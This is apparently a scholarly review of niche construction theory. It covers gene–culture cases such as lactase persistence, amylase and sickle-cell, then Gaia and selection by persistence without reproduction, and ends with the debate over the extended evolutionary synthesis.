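These ratios compare models and do not give the probability that famine was the cause. A model in which selection varied with sunlight also fit better than one with constant selection, which is consistent with an older theory that milk supplied calcium where weak sunlight left people short of vitamin D. But sunlight varies with latitude, and so might the frequency of an allele that simply spread from a northern origin. Crowding and population crashes also affect many things besides diarrhoea. There is fairly good evidence that selection varied with hardship, but only indirect evidence of how the allele saved lives.

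Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, proposes a simpler mechanism, in which people who digest lactose get more energy from the same milk. A litre of cow's milk contains about 297 calories in fat, 212 in lactose and 128 in protein. Curtis leaves out the protein and calculates an advantage of up to 70 per cent. Including protein lowers this to 50 per cent, and it falls to about 20 per cent if gut bacteria also recover half the energy in undigested lactose. Even that could save lives in a famine, and the mechanism doesn't require anyone to fall ill. But the benefit should grow with the amount of milk people drink, and milk use did not predict selection in Europe. Extra calories are therefore more convincing as part of the famine explanation than as an alternative to it.

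The pattern in South Asia is harder to explain by famine and disease alone. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, analysed about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Steppe herders had brought the lactase persistence allele to South Asia about 3,500 years ago. In most groups, the allele was about as common as their share of steppe herder ancestry would predict, so no further selection was needed to explain its frequency.

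The exceptions were the Toda of southern India and the Gujjar of Pakistan, the only two herding groups in the sample. About 90 per cent of people in both can digest lactose. The researchers simulated small founding populations and found that chance alone was very unlikely to have made the allele so common. They estimated selection at 4.7 per cent per generation in the Toda and 3.3 per cent in the Gujjar.

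Neighbouring groups that didn't herd probably suffered similar famines and diseases, yet they show no sign of selection. This suggests that reliance on milk, perhaps fresh milk, mattered after all. Both findings could be right if hardship strengthened selection mainly among people who drank a lot of fresh milk. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much fresh milk people drank in the past, which they have not yet done.

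People can also change their food so that their genes matter less. Antonosyan and colleagues found milk proteins in the hardened dental plaque of about a quarter of 60 well-preserved individuals from Armenia, the earliest from the Middle Bronze Age (2500 to 1550 BC). Yet the frequency of the lactase persistence allele among Armenians today is only 6 to 8 per cent. Armenians have traditionally fermented much of their milk into a yoghurt called *matsun*. Fermentation lowers the milk's lactose content and may have weakened selection for the allele. Mongolian and Central Asian herders also rely heavily on dairy foods, though most are not lactase persistent.

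#### A feedback loop with one weak half

*The Anthropocene condition*, an essay on how people came to alter the whole planet, presents dairying as a runaway process like the one Rendell and colleagues modelled. In this account, drinking milk favours the lactase persistence allele, and the allele makes people depend more on dairying, which favours the allele further. There is good evidence that drinking milk favours the allele, but little evidence from Europe that the allele makes people depend more on dairying. Milk use was widespread there long before the allele was, and carriers today are hardly more likely to drink milk than non-carriers.

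Selection may also have acted on neighbouring genes. Kerdoncuff and colleagues cite evidence that some genes close to the lactase gene affect immunity. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports that the milk allele began to spread about 6,000 years ago, but that most of the selected variants around it began to spread earlier. The allele could therefore have spread partly by hitchhiking with these variants. Hitchhiking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several different mutations that keep lactase active have spread among herders on different continents.

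### Starch and malaria

Amylase, an enzyme in saliva and pancreatic juice, breaks down starch. People vary in how many copies of the amylase genes they have. Bolognini and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, found more copies in farming populations than in fishing, hunting and herding ones. Using 533 ancient genomes, they also found that versions of the amylase region with extra gene copies had become more common in western Eurasia over the past 12,000 years.

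*Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation* (Yılmaz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar increase among European farmers over the past 4,000 years, but traces a common version with three copies of the salivary gene as far back as 800,000 years. Farming therefore can't explain why extra copies first arose, though it may well explain why they spread recently. This case is weaker than the milk case because it is less clear how much an extra copy helps someone who eats a lot of starch.

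The sickle-cell allele has a clear benefit, but its connection with farming is unclear. One copy protects against severe malaria, while two cause sickle-cell disease. If people with two copies have no children, and malaria reduces the fitness of people with no copies by a fraction *s* relative to people with one, the allele settles at a frequency of *s*/(1 + *s*). If farming raised *s* from 0.05 to 0.11, the allele's frequency would rise from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

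*Evolving the Anthropocene* includes the usual argument that farmers who cultivated rainforest land increased the number of mosquitoes, which favoured resistance to malaria. This is plausible, but Laval and colleagues (2019), in *Recent Adaptive Acquisition by African Rainforest Hunter-Gatherers of the Late Pleistocene Sickle-Cell Mutation*, estimated that the sickle-cell allele arose about 22,000 years ago, long before farming. Malaria must already have been dangerous enough to keep it in the population. Ancient DNA from before and after the first cultivation could show whether farming made the allele more common, but DNA survives poorly in tropical heat.

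### Searching the whole genome

Researchers can also look for selection without choosing a gene in advance. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 15,836 ancient people in Europe and neighbouring regions. At each position in the genome, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helped to predict which alleles that person carried, after allowing for ancestry. They found 479 places, including the lactase region, where the probability of selection was above 99 per cent.

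Selection on traits related to immunity and inflammation was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations or closer contact with animals as causes. All of these are effects of human niche construction, but their scan shows when alleles spread, not why. Selection could also reverse direction. One allele that makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to 9 per cent between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to 3 per cent.

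In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) compared five regions of the world. In both Europe and East Asia, they found selection on a version of *FADS1*, a gene that helps the body make certain fatty acids. Biologists think this version suits a diet with a lot of plants. Because the two regions took up farming separately, a similar response in both is better evidence that farming drove the selection than a response in one would be. They found no significant signals in Africa or South Asia, but the test was less sensitive there, and a regional average can miss selection in particular groups, such as the Toda and Gujjar.

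Colbran and colleagues also found that selection on the milk allele in Europe was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. This is consistent with the allele's negligible effects today, but harder to reconcile with the famine and disease explanation, because both remained common in Europe for many centuries afterwards. Selection may have weakened partly because the allele became more common. A second copy adds nothing to a person's ability to digest milk, so the average advantage of each copy shrinks as more people carry one.

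### Why the practices themselves spread

The genetic changes that followed farming don't explain why people farm. A practice may spread because it benefits the people who follow it. If herding families raise more children and teach them to herd, herding increases much as a helpful allele would. Some of the spread of dairying fits this description. Evershed and colleagues think that intensive dairying probably reached southern Britain with farmers who moved there from the continent, rather than through local people copying their neighbours. There was therefore selection of dairying in Sober's sense. But those farmers also brought other ways of producing food, so we can't tell how much of it was selection for dairying, in which dairying itself caused the increase.

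People also copy those who seem successful, and this can spread a practice without affecting how many children anyone has. In a well-known model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each person tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or error. The average level of skill, z̄, then changes each generation by

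Δz̄ = −α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. If α is seven times β, skill improves only in populations of more than about 600 people. A large population can therefore keep improving a technique even though most learners do it badly.

People choose whom to copy by the success they can see. Others will copy a farmer whose irrigation produces a large harvest, even if salt ruins the fields fifty years later. People may also copy habits that had nothing to do with the success, so a harmful practice can spread along with a useful one.

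Competition between groups can favour practices that individuals would rather avoid, such as digging shared canals. The earlier condition for building in large groups, rb > c, still applies if r measures how much more likely group members are to share the practice than would be expected by chance. If a canal returns twenty times what each digger puts in, digging can spread once r exceeds 0.05. Rules and pressure to conform can keep r above that level among unrelated people, as long as groups with canals grow faster or attract more imitators than those without.

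*Evolving the Anthropocene* considers whether this kind of selection is needed to explain why societies have tended to grow larger and alter their environments more intensively. Competition between groups would produce that trend. But larger populations also need more food and contain more people to copy, so the trend alone can't show how much group competition contributed.

### Restraint on a shared planet

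Human niche construction now affects the whole planet, through climate change, deforestation and the spread of farmland and cities. Some of the damage encourages practices that cause more damage. *The Anthropocene condition* describes how hunters and fishers who deplete their preferred species then benefit from methods of catching other species, which they deplete too.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions* that competition between groups has long favoured larger groups that exploit their environments more heavily. Such competition cannot favour restraint by humanity as a whole in the same way, because humanity has no rival group to outcompete. Cutting emissions is also a commons problem, since a country that does so pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, and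 its competitors may gain from burning the fuel it leaves.

This is a good reason not to expect global restraint to evolve without deliberate effort, but a weaker reason to think it impossible, because people, unlike bacteria in a flask, can foresee damage and negotiate. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* likewise considers what cultural evolution can be expected to produce by itself, and draws conclusions about the need for policy and deliberate intervention. Such intervention has worked at least once, when governments used the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had workable substitutes for many of those chemicals, and replacing fossil fuels requires changes to far more of the economy.

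## Selection by persistence, without reproduction

Humanity as a whole has no rival. The biosphere, meaning all living things, has no rival either, and it leaves no offspring. Yet the Earth has stayed habitable for about four billion years, and life seems to have helped. If selection favoured that help because it kept the planet habitable, then selection must have acted on something that does not reproduce.

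### The Gaia hypothesis

In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things together act as a control system that keeps the planet's chemistry, and possibly its climate, suitable for life. They called this the Gaia hypothesis. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes the main evidence for it. Temperatures have broadly allowed liquid water throughout the Earth's history, although the Sun has brightened. Organisms recycle elements such as nitrogen far faster than new supplies arrive. If someone sealed the Earth's air and surface rock in a container for 10,000 years, both would change considerably because nothing would replace the gases that reacted away, whereas Martian air and rock would hardly change.

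Critics point out that ice has covered nearly the whole planet more than once, and that new forms of life have made conditions worse at least as often as better. They don't deny that life affects habitability. Hermida and Okasha (2025) explain in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* that the dispute is over whether life regulates the planet for its own benefit or whether a habitable planet is just a lucky by-product.

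The biologist Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that the harm done by "irresponsible" organisms might take thousands or millions of years to appear. By then, mutants with a short-term advantage would have replaced the responsible ones. Dawkins added in 1982 that bodies regulate themselves well because individuals whose bodies did so passed on more genes. Planets could evolve in the same way only if there were many rival biospheres, most of them dead, and the successful ones sent copies of their life to new planets. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, quote both objections at length. Lovelock (2003) eventually accepted that both critics were right about what selection acts on.

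Lovelock's best-known response was Daisyworld, a computer model that he and Andrew Watson published in 1983. The model's planet has black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies, which reflect it and cool them. Both grow best at the same temperature. When the planet is too cold, the black daisies grow better and warm it, and when it is too hot, the white daisies grow better and cool it. The planet's temperature stays near the daisies' optimum as its sun brightens. This works only because the trait that benefits a daisy also happens to correct the planet's temperature. If white daisies preferred colder conditions than black ones, they could cool the planet, benefit from the cold and cool it further. Ordinary selection could produce either kind of daisy, so Daisyworld shows that organisms can regulate a planet but not why they would evolve to do so.

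### Selection among survivors

Doolittle later changed his mind, arguing in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) that differences in survival can be enough for natural selection, even if nothing reproduces. For example, 1,000 planets might have life, and half of them might have a feature that stabilises their climate. If life has a 1 per cent chance of dying out every 100 million years on a stabilised planet and a 10 per cent chance on any other, then after two billion years it would survive on about 409 of the stabilised planets and 61 of the others. Stabilised planets would make up 87 per cent of those that still have life, up from 50 per cent, although no planet has reproduced.

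Hermida and Okasha accept that this is natural selection and that it can give a function to something that began as a by-product. For example, selection might favour animals that leave home before breeding, because they avoid mating with relatives. As a by-product, their species spreads over a wider area, which makes it less likely to go extinct. If species with wide ranges outlast others for that reason, selection among species favours a wide range, even though selection among individuals favoured only leaving home.

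However, selection through survival can do little to build complex traits. In the example, it never increased the number of stabilised planets but only removed the others faster. Suppose that good regulation needs five features, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of arising on a planet. Only one planet in 100,000 would have all five. If planets reproduced, those with the first feature could multiply until they were common, and the second would then have many chances to arise alongside it. Without reproduction, all five have to arise on one planet by chance, unless selection among the organisms there happens to favour them.

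Doolittle relies on this lower level of selection to produce the features that make biospheres last. That is reasonable, but it means that selection by survival explains only why some biospheres last, not how they got those features.

### A population of one

The imaginary planets also form a population, whereas we have only one Earth to explain. Hermida and Okasha use an example of Sober's to show why this matters. All the children in a class are good at music, either because each of them had excellent lessons or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Lessons explain how each child became musical, while the exam explains why the class contains these children rather than others. Natural selection works like the exam. An account of how the Earth became more stable is more like the lessons, because it describes changes in one individual.

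It is also hard to tell selection from luck when there is only one biosphere. If a coin weighted towards heads lands heads on its only toss, we can't tell whether the weighting made the difference. Similarly, a biosphere might acquire a stabilising feature and then survive for some other reason.

Doolittle looks for the missing population in the distant past. All known organisms descend from a single ancestor, which probably lived among competitors whose descendants all died out. Its descendants may have lasted because they shared a genetic code and could exchange useful genes. Hermida and Okasha accept that such selection may have happened, but reply that these competitors must have disappeared very early, before most of the traits that supposedly regulate the planet had evolved. Selection against those competitors therefore seems unable to explain the later traits.

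### Trial and error on one planet

In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) distinguish selection by survival from "sequential selection", which needs only one planet. In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues trace sequential selection to a machine that Ross Ashby built in the 1940s from four bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of its variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement.

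Life could find stability in a similar way. If a new kind of organism degrades the environment badly enough, most life dies and the survivors form a different community. This repeats until a community happens to keep conditions steady and so lasts. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that this process finds good enough arrangements but can't refine them as natural selection can. In one model they describe, life typically recovered stability 10 to 30 times before a global extinction.

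Boyle objects that the argument assumes some life survives every collapse. If each collapse had a 10 per cent chance of killing everything, life would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them.

Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, argues that collapses should become rarer if some diversity carries over from one community to the next. He compares the biosphere to a gas molecule moving through connected boxes of different sizes. The molecule will probably spend most of its time in the largest box because there are more places to be in it. Large, diverse biospheres can likewise take many more forms than small, simple ones, so a biosphere that changes at random will tend to become more diverse and stay that way. Lenton cites several models in which diverse communities are also harder to disrupt. Boyle doubts that diversity reliably brings stability, and the models can't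 show whether it did so on Earth.

Even if Lenton is right, this wouldn't be selection for improving the environment. Lenton points out that the tendency towards larger boxes needs neither selection nor biology. He also concedes that differential survival alone doesn't explain why a biosphere would tend to acquire stabilising features.

### Competition within the biosphere

The biosphere contains populations, such as communities in different places. Lenton and colleagues describe simulated microbes living in a network of connected flasks. Communities that improved conditions in their own flask grew denser, so more of their members drifted into neighbouring flasks, and over time conditions improved across the network. But this works only when conditions differ from place to place, and well-mixed air is effectively the same everywhere.

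Doolittle has also proposed that nutrient cycles compete, under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". Many different microbes can carry out each step of the nitrogen cycle, so the cycle can continue while the species in it change. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) simulated two routes for recycling an imaginary nutrient. The short route had two steps, the long route had three, and the two routes shared one step. By-products of the short route slowly used up a chemical store. Once the store ran out, the climate changed abruptly and suppressed a species that the long route needed.

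The short route then replaced the long one, although selection never favoured the genes for either route over the other. The outcome depended heavily on timing. In one comparison, the short route took over when the climate changed 10 times more slowly than the organisms did, but not when it changed 20 times more slowly.

The takeover also reduced the available nutrient, which Boyle and colleagues compare to a tragedy of the commons. So even where cycles compete by persisting, the winning cycle only has to outlast its rivals and need not make the planet more habitable. Similarly, cyanobacteria could displace other bacteria by releasing oxygen that removed their iron.

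### Builders without parents

Selection for improving the environment is still possible among things that don't reproduce. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated a case of this in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. In their model, the environment makes each individual from scratch, and none has parents.

Selection is usually thought to require that offspring inherit their parents' traits. Papale and colleagues instead require "memory", which they define as stability in the mix of variants in a population over time. Reproduction can produce this stability, but so can a lasting change to the environment. The mix changes at random if there is too little memory, and no new variants can enter it if there is too much.

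The model has two types of unit, A and B. Each type has a rate at which the environment produces it, a decay rate, and a building strength. Whenever a unit appears, it leaves a mark on its surroundings that makes them produce more units of its own type. At regular intervals, an "extinction" destroys every unit but leaves the marks in place.

The marks can increase a type's numbers just as reproduction does. Suppose that a site makes one A and two Bs in the first round, and each A leaves a mark that permanently raises the site's output of A by half a unit per round. Output of A is then 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and it overtakes B in the third round even if every unit dies at the end of each round. The numbers would be the same if each A instead lived for one round and left an average of 1.5 offspring.

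#### What happened in the simulations

In the first set of runs, extinctions occurred every two steps, and the environment initially produced B twice as fast as A. In the second set, extinctions occurred every 50 steps, and the environment produced both equally fast, but B lasted 20 steps and A only 10. The table shows the results.

| B's advantage | Which type builds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster production | Only A | With unlimited resources, A reaches 83 per cent after two extinctions |
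| Faster production | Both, A twice as strongly | B leads at first, but A comes to dominate |
| Longer life | Neither | B dominates |
| Longer life | Only A | A quickly dominates |
| Longer life | Both, A twice as strongly | A and B coexist in similar numbers |
| Longer life | Both, A four times as strongly | A dominates before the first extinction |

Building therefore gave A an advantage that sometimes outweighed faster production or longer life. Competition for resources could also slow A's increase. When both types built and resources were limited, A took more than a dozen extinctions to become about as common as it quickly became when only A built.

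The last simulation used a grid of 100 sites, only one of which produced A at the start. B lasted twice as long as A but couldn't build. Every 20 steps there was an extinction, which each unit had a 1 per cent chance of surviving by moving to a neighbouring site. Any A that moved altered the new site. A made up most of the population after 20 extinctions and nearly all of it after 35.

#### What the model assumes

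In Sober's terms, this is selection for building, because A spreads as a result of its marks. Each mark benefits only later units of the same type, never the unit that left it. This resembles Lehmann's argument about benefits that outlast the builder, except that Lehmann's beneficiaries inherit the builder's gene.

The model's most important assumption is that each mark favours the type that made it. If A's marks raised production of both types by the same proportion, A would stay at one third of the population in the simplified example, however much it built. The assumption therefore rules out the commons problem. The model shows that selection can favour building without reproduction when the benefits return to the builder's type, but it doesn't show how often they do. Papale and colleagues suggest that corporations and social institutions may evolve in this way. They would need to leave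 marks that favour their own type over its competitors, as would trained AI models, which also don't reproduce.

The marks also have to last. If each mark in the simplified example worked for only one round, A's output would level off at two, and A would never overtake B. Papale and colleagues leave the effect of fading marks to future work.

No new variation arises in the model, so selection can only change the proportions of two types the researchers supplied. It can't improve A's building or combine several useful changes, which is how reproducing organisms evolve complex adaptations. Papale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding new variants to later versions.

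It is also debatable whether the last simulation excludes reproduction. A site that has never made A starts making it only after an A arrives from elsewhere. That first A is rather like a parent of the later ones, although the site makes them. The single-site runs avoid this problem because only the marks survive the extinctions.

#### Could this explain how reproduction began?

Papale and colleagues apply their model to the origin of life. If natural selection requires reproduction, it can't explain how reproduction first evolved, a problem their model would solve. They focus on hydrothermal vents, structures on the sea floor with tiny pores where early chemistry might have taken place. Some sets of chemical reactions sustain themselves because their products speed up each reaction in the set. A molecule that helped to start such a set in a pore would cause the pore to make more molecules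 like it. Bursts of hot fluid could take the place of the model's extinctions.

The simulations give good reason to think that this kind of selection is possible in principle, but little reason to think that it happened in vents. Papale and colleagues say that the model isn't meant to represent the chemistry precisely. A real mark would have to survive heat that destroyed the molecules responsible for it, and then favour molecules of that kind over others that use the same ingredients. Chemists could look in artificial vents for such a mark, perhaps a mineral deposit that speeds up the reactions that helped form it.

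Papale and colleagues also suggest that pores dominated by A could have been forerunners of cells, since such pores multiply as A spreads across the grid. But the pores don't divide or become better at spreading, and they couldn't, because the model introduces no new variation. The model therefore offers a possible starting point for the evolution of reproduction, but doesn't show reproduction evolving.

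## Is niche construction an evolutionary process in its own right?

In the simulations by Papale and colleagues, construction replaces reproduction. Where organisms do reproduce, it is less clear what construction contributes beyond changing the selection acting on them. On their website, Niche Construction, the theory's proponents agree with their critics that niche construction happens, but the two sides disagree about its place in evolutionary theory.

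Scott-Phillips and colleagues set out the disagreement especially clearly because they took opposite sides in one article. Laland defended niche construction theory, and the other four argued against it. All five accept that biologists can study niche construction with standard evolutionary theory and did so before anyone proposed a separate theory.

### Two descriptions of the milk case

The table shows how the two sides describe the spread of the lactase persistence allele after dairying began.

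| Question | Sceptics | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| What did dairying do? | It changed the diet, so carriers of the allele began to leave more descendants | It caused the genetic change and was more than a background condition |
| What raised the allele's frequency? | Natural selection | Natural selection, in a direction that dairying set |
| Does dairying resemble a change in climate? | Yes, because both can change which alleles do best | No, because people's activity produced the change and kept it going |

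Laland gives three reasons for treating dairying differently from a change in climate. First, people acted on what they had learned, so they produced conditions that could hardly have arisen otherwise, such as a regular supply of milk for adults. Second, that supply depended on how many people kept herds, generation after generation, whereas the climate can change regardless of what a population does. Third, dairying spread without any gene for it, so earlier selection for such a gene can't explain it.

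The second reason seems the most important, because Lewontin's equations also make the environment depend on the organism. It matters most when the genetic change feeds back on the practice. There is little sign of that in Europe, so the theory's best-known example looks much like adaptation to a new climate.

Laland also credits researchers sympathetic to the theory with correcting the earlier belief that the allele came first. Sceptics reply that a mistaken hypothesis doesn't discredit the framework behind it, because standard theory explains the corrected order equally well. They are right, although a framework that makes the correct hypothesis easier to think of is still useful.

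### What counts as a process

The sceptics define biological evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population, and an evolutionary process as anything that causes that change. They list four such processes. Mutation and migration supply variants, while natural selection and drift (random changes in frequency) sort them. Niche construction affects gene frequencies only through these four, usually by changing selection. The sceptics therefore think that calling it a fifth process confuses a process with one of its causes.

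Laland uses "process" more broadly, for anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution. This part of the dispute is largely about what the word means. If a process must change gene frequencies directly, niche construction is not one, whatever biologists discover about beavers or earthworms. Under Laland's definition, it is one if its effects on selection are systematic.

The broader definition is too loose, though. The northern climate cooled over millions of years, which may have steadily favoured beavers that built dams. Under it, cooling would also count as an evolutionary process, which neither side wants. Advocates could require the bias to come from the organisms' own activity, but then feedback, rather than consistency, would set niche construction apart.

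The narrower definition also has a difficulty. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022) illustrates it with habitat choice. Suppose 100 green and 100 brown beetles live in a wood that is half leaves and half bare bark. If every beetle moves to the half where its colour hides it, the share of green beetles among the leaves rises from 50 to 100 per cent, although no beetle has died or left more young than another. Both groups now match their surroundings. The sceptics can classify the movement as migration and keep their list of four evolutionary processes, but they also hold that only natural selection explains adaptation. They would have to say either that this match isn't adaptation or that it results from earlier selection for choosing a matching habitat.

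Edelaar and his co-authors also use the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the value of a parent's trait, w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, because it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(w × Δz) is the average of Δz across parents, weighted by their number of offspring.

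Suppose all the birds in a population build nests with walls 10 centimetres thick. After a cold spring they learn to build them 12 centimetres thick, and their young copy the new design. If every bird leaves the same number of young, the covariance is zero, but E(w × Δz) is 2, so the average rises by 2 centimetres without selection. Edelaar and colleagues treat the inheritance of useful responses like this one as a second driver of adaptive evolution, alongside natural selection. The sceptics could answer that no gene has changed in frequency, so nothing has evolved. The equation shows where the two sides differ, but not which changes should be called evolution.

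### Does construction suit the environment to the organism?

The biologist George Williams wrote in 1992 that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". The sceptics take a similar view. Natural selection systematically retains variants that raise fitness, but they see no process that systematically retains helpful changes to the environment and removes harmful ones. For instance, parasites competing inside a host may extract its resources so fast that they kill it sooner.

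Advocates reply that organisms could not survive if they altered their surroundings at random. Laland (2018), in *The extended synthesis*, gives the example of hermit crabs on land. They live in old snail shells, which suit them because earlier crabs used and remodeled the shells. In a 2012 experiment by Laidre, adult crabs given unmodified shells could not fit inside, and none survived for 24 hours. Ants or mammals attacked some of them, and others dried out.

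In the joint article, Laland claims only that construction usually benefits the constructor in the short term, because selection or learning would remove harmful activities. He concedes much of the sceptics' case where selection removes them, because selection then explains why the remaining activities are helpful.

Learning gives Laland a better argument. People can keep the house designs that work in their climate and abandon the others without any change in their genes. Laland's side says human housing improves the fit between people and their environment without being an adaptation in the strict sense. Sceptics can answer that selection produced the ability to learn, which is true but doesn't explain why a particular house suits a particular climate.

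Even so, an activity can benefit an organism while damaging its surroundings, as when *Paenibacillus* digests sugar. Sceptics add that any alteration also affects other species, and the argument about short-term benefit doesn't apply to those species.

### A broad definition and an old subject

The sceptics point out that the standard definition covers almost everything organisms do. It includes the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal's body and even the chemical changes a decomposing corpse makes in the ground. Yet the 2003 book states on its first page that this role of organisms in evolution "has not been subject to a great deal of investigation". The sceptics argue that if niche construction includes all these effects, biologists have been investigating it all along.

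Laland defends the breadth of the definition because effects that look trivial can turn out to matter, as the droppings of the Negev snails did. He suggests applying the term only where it helps. Discarded shells are worth calling niche construction if other animals use them, or if enough accumulate to alter selection on later generations. This is sensible advice for choosing what to study, but it weakens the general claim. If many alterations have no effect on evolution, niche construction as defined is not always an evolutionary process, even in the broad sense of the word.

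Biologists had studied many ways in which organisms alter selection. Theories of social behaviour, sexual selection and coevolution all depend on such effects. In the African butterfly *Acraea encedon*, for example, bacteria that kill males have left some populations mostly female. Females there gather in groups and court the remaining males, reversing the usual roles. Biologists did not need niche construction theory to study this reversal.

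Laland answers that earlier work was piecemeal and that much of it concerned direct interactions, such as those between mates. His theory focuses on indirect effects through physical resources, which can last for generations. But botanists had already studied some of these effects. *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004), a review of the 2003 book, notes that the ecologist F. E. Clements had recognised nearly a century earlier that the first plants on a site often change it in ways that allow other species to replace them. This only partly answers Laland, because Clements's theory concerned which species live in a place, not how they evolve there.

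The argument became much more hostile in 2017, when Manan Gupta and four colleagues in India published a long critique. They accused the theory's proponents of exaggerating how much biologists had neglected niche construction, how large and important its mathematical theory was, and how comparable niche construction was to natural selection as a process. Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017), in *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target*, replied that they had never said biologists neglected the phenomenon, only that biologists rarely recognised it as an evolutionary process. They pointed out that they had spent 65 pages of their book reviewing earlier findings.

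That distinction doesn't fully answer the charge. Gupta, Prasad and colleagues (2017) replied in *Feldman et al. do protest too much, we think* that their evidence showed biologists had long used niche construction to explain evolution without using the name. If so, biologists lacked only the term. Each side also accused the other of poor scholarship, and Feldman and his co-authors wrote that the critique "should never have been published", which didn't address its argument.

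### Has the theory predicted anything new?

In the joint article, both sides agree that researchers could, in principle, derive every prediction of niche construction theory from standard theory. Laland points out that the same is true of other useful theories, including kin selection, which explains how helping relatives can evolve. He argues that niche construction theory has in practice led researchers to results they might otherwise have missed, such as long delays in the response to selection and the spread of costly niche-constructing traits by hitchhiking.

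The sceptics answer that anyone who models a neglected subject will find something new. Before revising evolutionary theory, they want a prediction, made in advance, of something standard theory could not explain.

A model of niche construction built from standard population genetics is unlikely to meet that demand. Feldman and colleagues accept that their models use standard methods and that some of the results were predictable. Gupta and colleagues had asked, more reasonably, which major insights were not already obvious from similar standard models, and they complained that they got no answer. The long delays are perhaps the best candidate for such an insight, but geneticists had already found shorter delays in models of maternal inheritance.

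Feldman and his co-authors estimate that 30 to 40 of the more than a thousand publications on niche construction make up its mathematical theory. They argue that the theory would be valuable even without the mathematics, because it has inspired research on subjects from the origin of language to the beginnings of farming. That influence shows that many researchers find the idea helpful, but not that niche construction is a separate process. In 2004, Manning and Godfray noted that the 2003 book itself accepted a stricter standard, that the theory must produce significant new biology. They thought it had not yet done so.

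### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Niche construction is also part of a larger dispute. In the 1930s and 1940s, biologists combined natural selection with genetics in what they call the modern synthesis, which still forms the core of evolutionary theory. Some biologists now propose an "extended evolutionary synthesis" that gives a larger role to niche construction and three other phenomena:

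- **Developmental bias:** the way bodies develop makes some forms more likely than others. In one group of centipedes, for example, all of the more than 1,000 species have an odd number of leg-bearing segments.
- **Plasticity:** an organism's form or behaviour responds to its surroundings, as when soil affects the shape of a plant's leaves.
- **Inheritance beyond genes:** parents pass on learned habits, altered environments and chemical marks on DNA.

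In 2014 the journal *Nature* published both sides of the argument under the title *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Laland and seven colleagues answered "Yes, urgently". They argued that standard theory fails to distinguish between termites adapting to their mounds and organisms adapting to volcanic eruptions. An eruption is a one-off event unrelated to organisms' activities, whereas termites build in much the same way in every generation, so the selection their mounds create keeps a similar direction.

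The contrast between mounds and volcanoes is real, but volcanoes are a convenient choice. Caves also stay much the same for thousands of generations, and animals adapt to them without having built them. To show that construction matters in itself, and not just because it makes conditions stable, biologists would have to compare mounds with caves.

Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues answered "No, all is well". They agreed that the four phenomena are important and said they study them too, but described them as "add-ons" to the basic processes of evolution. In their view, none of the four is essential for evolution, although each can change its course. They also argued that many other subjects, such as interactions between genes, deserve more attention just as much.

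This answers the charge of neglect well, but it is a weaker argument about importance, because something that isn't essential to evolution in general can still explain a great deal about beavers.

### Can the causes be separated?

According to *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, a study of the extended synthesis movement, proponents often argue that research in neglected fields has produced enough data at odds with standard theory to require a revision. Uller and Helanterä (2017) argue instead, in *Niche Construction and Conceptual Change in Evolutionary Biology*, that the two sides mostly accept the same data but disagree about how the causes of evolution relate to one another.

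Uller and Helanterä argue that standard theory treats variation, differences in fitness and inheritance as "quasi-independent", meaning that each supplies material to the next without changing how the next works. They compare this to painting a house, where one person buys the paint, another mixes it and a third applies it. The buyer's choice affects the colour of the house, but not how the painter works. Similarly, in standard theory, selection affects which genes reach the next generation, but not how parents pass them on.

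On this assumption, if niche construction keeps improving the fit between organisms and their surroundings, past selection on genes must explain why. Advocates think the processes are too closely intertwined for that. Uller and Helanterä give the example of Florida's beach mice, which a single DNA change has made pale. Predators are less likely to notice pale mice on sand, so the coat's evolution fits the standard assumption well. But a mouse's choice of where to live also affects how well its coat matches the ground, and its caution and the nest it builds for its young affect its risk from predators. A mouse may adjust this behaviour after escaping a predator, so the same experience can affect both its traits and how well they work.

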